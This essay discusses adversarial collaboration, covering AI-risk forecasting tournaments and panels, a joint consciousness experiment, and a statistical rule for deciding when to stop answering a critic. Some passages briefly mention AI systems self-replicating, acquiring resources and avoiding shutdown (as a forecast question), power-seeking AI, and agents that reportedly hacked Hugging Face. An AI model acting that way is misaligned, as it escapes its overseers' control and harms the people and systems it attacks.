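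The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, for a total of about 1,200 hours if the averages were close to the medians. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would either kill everyone or cause a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

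Even the small movement in estimates had little to do with the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that six worried participants lowered their estimates, and that three of the six attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain the result either, since each group could summarise them well.

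Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful a question was by asking people in advance what they would believe after each possible answer. In one of their examples, a worried participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and sees a one in five chance of some reassuring development by 2030. She will lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if it happens and raise it to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must if she is consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues count this question as 5 to 10 percent as informative as an oracle who could tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the people in each group had a question this informative.

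Few questions were useful to both the skeptics and the worried group. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the other questions that mattered to the worried group were about whether researchers could make AI safe. The skeptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI systems observed seeking power.

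The groups also viewed history differently. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future. The worried group had in mind the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. But both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, with the skeptics at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

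One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that when a long argument fails to move clever people with good track records, that is a strong sign the argument is not good enough. People who believe they are working to save the world also have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. This criticism deserved more weight in 2024 than it does now, because the superforecasters' record turned out to be worst on AI. It still has some force, because the worried group was not a neutral sample. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the people in it.

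Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of important new information. A community that drives out its moderate skeptics therefore loses people whose later changes of mind, in either direction, would have been useful evidence for the others.

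### What the newer panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. Its three-year panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the experts gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The table sets these estimates, from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), beside those from the 2022 tournament.

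| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited different experts in 2022 and 2026, so the rows don't show anyone changing their mind. Without assuming anything about speed, the panel's experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

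The typical expert, then, thinks the risk this century is about five times higher if progress is rapid, and everyone will know by 2030 whether it was. A skeptic who doubts the danger mainly because she expects slow progress has a reason to return to the subject then. Other near-term questions are less useful. The experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters gave 70 percent. These forecasts are so close that knowing the answer won't help an onlooker decide which group to trust about larger disasters.

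The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that summer's accidents changed anyone's mind. Skeptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations would change their minds. Panel members do change their forecasts, though usually not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts, made nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale. Of 264 experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15 percent went more than a point higher and 11 percent more than a point lower.

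### A test that both sides designed

Consciousness researchers can run experiments, so their adversarial collaboration shows what the method can do under better conditions. Two of the field's leading theories had gathered support separately for years. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene represented, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and regions at the front of the brain are essential. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably near the back of the brain.

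*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that supporters of the two theories planned with neutral researchers, who call themselves the Cogitate Consortium. Before collecting the main data, they published three predictions, which results would count as passing or failing, and what they would conclude from each. Neutral teams did the measurements and analysis, tuning their methods on a third of the data and running the final tests on the rest.

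The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| What the researchers examined | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The front distinguished faces from objects but did not reliably show which way a face was turned | The back showed both |
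| How the brain keeps an image in mind | The front responded when an image appeared, but the predicted second response when it vanished was missing | Some electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the image lasted, but the magnetic recordings did not confirm this |
| Which regions work in step | The predicted link between the front and the visual areas was absent on the agreed measure and present on another | The predicted link within the back of the brain did not last as long as the image |

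Some of the failures were hard to explain away. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the pair of responses that workspace theory required. The analysis could detect that pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The result for brain regions working in step was more open to argument. The agreed measure is sensitive to noise and supported neither theory, so the researchers tried another, and its results fit workspace theory better.

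Neither camp gave up its theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on how scientists measure consciousness, reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. They could do this because the experiment tested each theory's prediction about where in the brain consciousness is found, not its central idea. As Lakatos would have predicted, each camp could change an assumption about the brain and keep that central idea, which he called the hard core.

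The two camps are still cooperating. Supporters of each theory are among those who signed *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a further joint experiment on monkeys and mice. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such work can be valuable even if the adversaries never change their minds, because other people might change theirs.

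The work was slow even though the brain data were available at once. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) dates the first meeting to March 2018 and publication to April 2025, including a pandemic delay.

### Do adversaries change their minds?

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that people had changed their beliefs, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Nobody said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly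 admitted thorough defeat.

Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. Isch and colleagues warn that these people had all finished or nearly finished a project. They approached 87 scholars, and none who had abandoned a project replied.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful recent case, in which two camps disagreed about when people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display. An AI model sorted the camps' claims, identified where they conflicted and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. Afterwards the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The question was narrow enough for two experiments to answer, though.

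Adversarial collaboration works poorly with the most difficult critics. Participants told Isch and colleagues that scholars should choose respectful, curious adversaries, and some doubted that every scholar has the temperament for it. Someone who has spent six years calling the other side frauds would not fit that description, even if their objection is sound. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a less committed colleague when a theory's main defender won't take part. A community could likewise look for a calmer person who shares the skeptic's view.

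### A stopping rule

A community that can't find out who is right still has to decide whether to reply to a critic again. It could base the decision on how often the critic's messages have contained something new. The rule below illustrates this with invented figures, and nobody has tested it on a real community.

A community can estimate the chance that its next exchange with a critic will bring a new point as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of exchanges so far and k is the number that brought a point the community had not considered. Statisticians call this formula the rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate starts at one half for a critic with no past exchanges and never reaches zero.

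Suppose 2 of a critic's 38 exchanges raised a new point. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one will is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. If a new point saves the community 20 hours of misdirected work, the next exchange would save an average of 1.5 hours (0.075 × 20). If a careful reply takes three hours, the community should stop replying. If a critic never raised a new point, the community should stop after five exchanges, when the chance is one in seven and the expected saving is 2.9 hours.

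Reading takes much less time than replying. If one member can read the critic's next message in 15 minutes, an expected gain of 1.5 hours is six times the time spent. With two new points on record, reading would remain worthwhile for about 240 exchanges. The figures that justify disengagement therefore count against a ban, unless the critic does harm that the rule leaves out, such as frightening newcomers away.

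The answer depends heavily on how much a new point is worth. If one new point in a hundred would show that the core claim is false, and so save 10,000 hours of work, that possibility alone makes the average new point worth 100 hours and the next exchange worth 7.5 hours. The community should then keep replying, at least where a reply is needed to draw the point out. A group whose core claim directs the work of hundreds of people can't reasonably use the figure of 20 hours.

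The formula also gives all 38 exchanges equal weight. If both new points came in the first ten, the critic has probably run out of them. If important new evidence has appeared since, the old count is little help in predicting how the critic will respond to it, and the community should start a new one.

### Who marks the critic's work?

k is the most doubtful number in the calculation, because the people being criticised decide what counts as a new point. If they recognise only half of the good points, 7.5 percent is the chance that the next exchange produces a point they will recognise, and the chance that it produces a good point is 15 percent. If each good point is worth 20 hours, the next exchange is worth three hours, exactly as long as the reply takes.

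But a good point saves work only once someone recognises it. If the same members write more replies and assess them in the same way, they will keep missing half of the good points. They would do better to spend the time finding someone else to assess the replies.

An outsider could read the 38 exchanges with the names removed and list the new points. At ten minutes per exchange, this would take a little over six hours, about as long as writing two more replies. Habryka thought a panel would take too many resources for LessWrong, but he was considering one that would judge a person's conduct over many years, which is harder to delegate than this short task.

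Comparing the two lists would also show roughly how much the members miss. Suppose the members found two new points, the outsider found three, and only one is on both lists. The members found one of the outsider's three, which suggests that they recognise about a third of the good points. The chance of a good point in the next exchange would then be about 22 percent, three times the original estimate. This is a rough guide because the numbers are so small. It is also likely to overstate the share that the members recognise if the outsider shares their assumptions, because both will then miss the same points.

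The choice of outsider therefore matters more than the formula. Scholars in adversarial collaborations recommended an arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter whom Isch and colleagues interviewed analysed the data without knowing each participant's condition, so that she could not favour either side. If a community and its critic can't agree on an arbiter, the community could let each side name one marker and publish both lists.

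AI models might do some of this work cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds of question. Judging whether an objection is new differs from forecasting, but a community could test a model on old exchanges whose value later became clear. In a dispute about AI risk, people on either side might distrust a model trained by an AI company.

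Outsiders can correct a community uninvited if it publishes enough for them to check. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute released its panel's first results, critics noticed that the report had mishandled a question asking panel members to predict the panel's own judgment. The Institute revised the report, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, published a detailed explanation of the error.

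For the same reason, a community that stops replying should write down why. A useful note would link to the standing answer, list the points the community counted as new, and name the evidence that would reopen the discussion. Isch and colleagues found that participants valued written agreements made before a project began, which one participant described as working "almost as a contract". The note lets the critic point to a particular exchange the community misjudged, instead of complaining in general that nobody listens.

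The decision to stop engaging should also have an end date. It could expire by default after perhaps a year, as the internet engineers' restrictions do after 30 days. A member who took no part in the earlier argument would then read what the critic has written since and report anything new. If the two sides have agreed on a revealing event, such as METR finding that an AI can avoid being shut down, the community should reopen the discussion as soon as it happens. For AI risk, 2030 is an obvious date for a larger review, since most of the questions from the 2023 project will have answers by then.

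Bets can commit both sides to a date and a test. Suppose the worried side gives the warning described earlier a 30 percent chance within a year and the skeptics give it 10 percent. A worried member pays a skeptic $20 and receives $100 if the warning occurs within the year. By their own estimates, each expects to gain $10 on average. This kind of bet doesn't work for extinction itself, because the worried member could never collect.

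In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that scientists would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus reports that Koch conceded in 2023, after the Cogitate Consortium announced its first results. Koch had represented integrated information theory in the consortium's experiment, and in 2026 he signed the protocol for testing the theory again.
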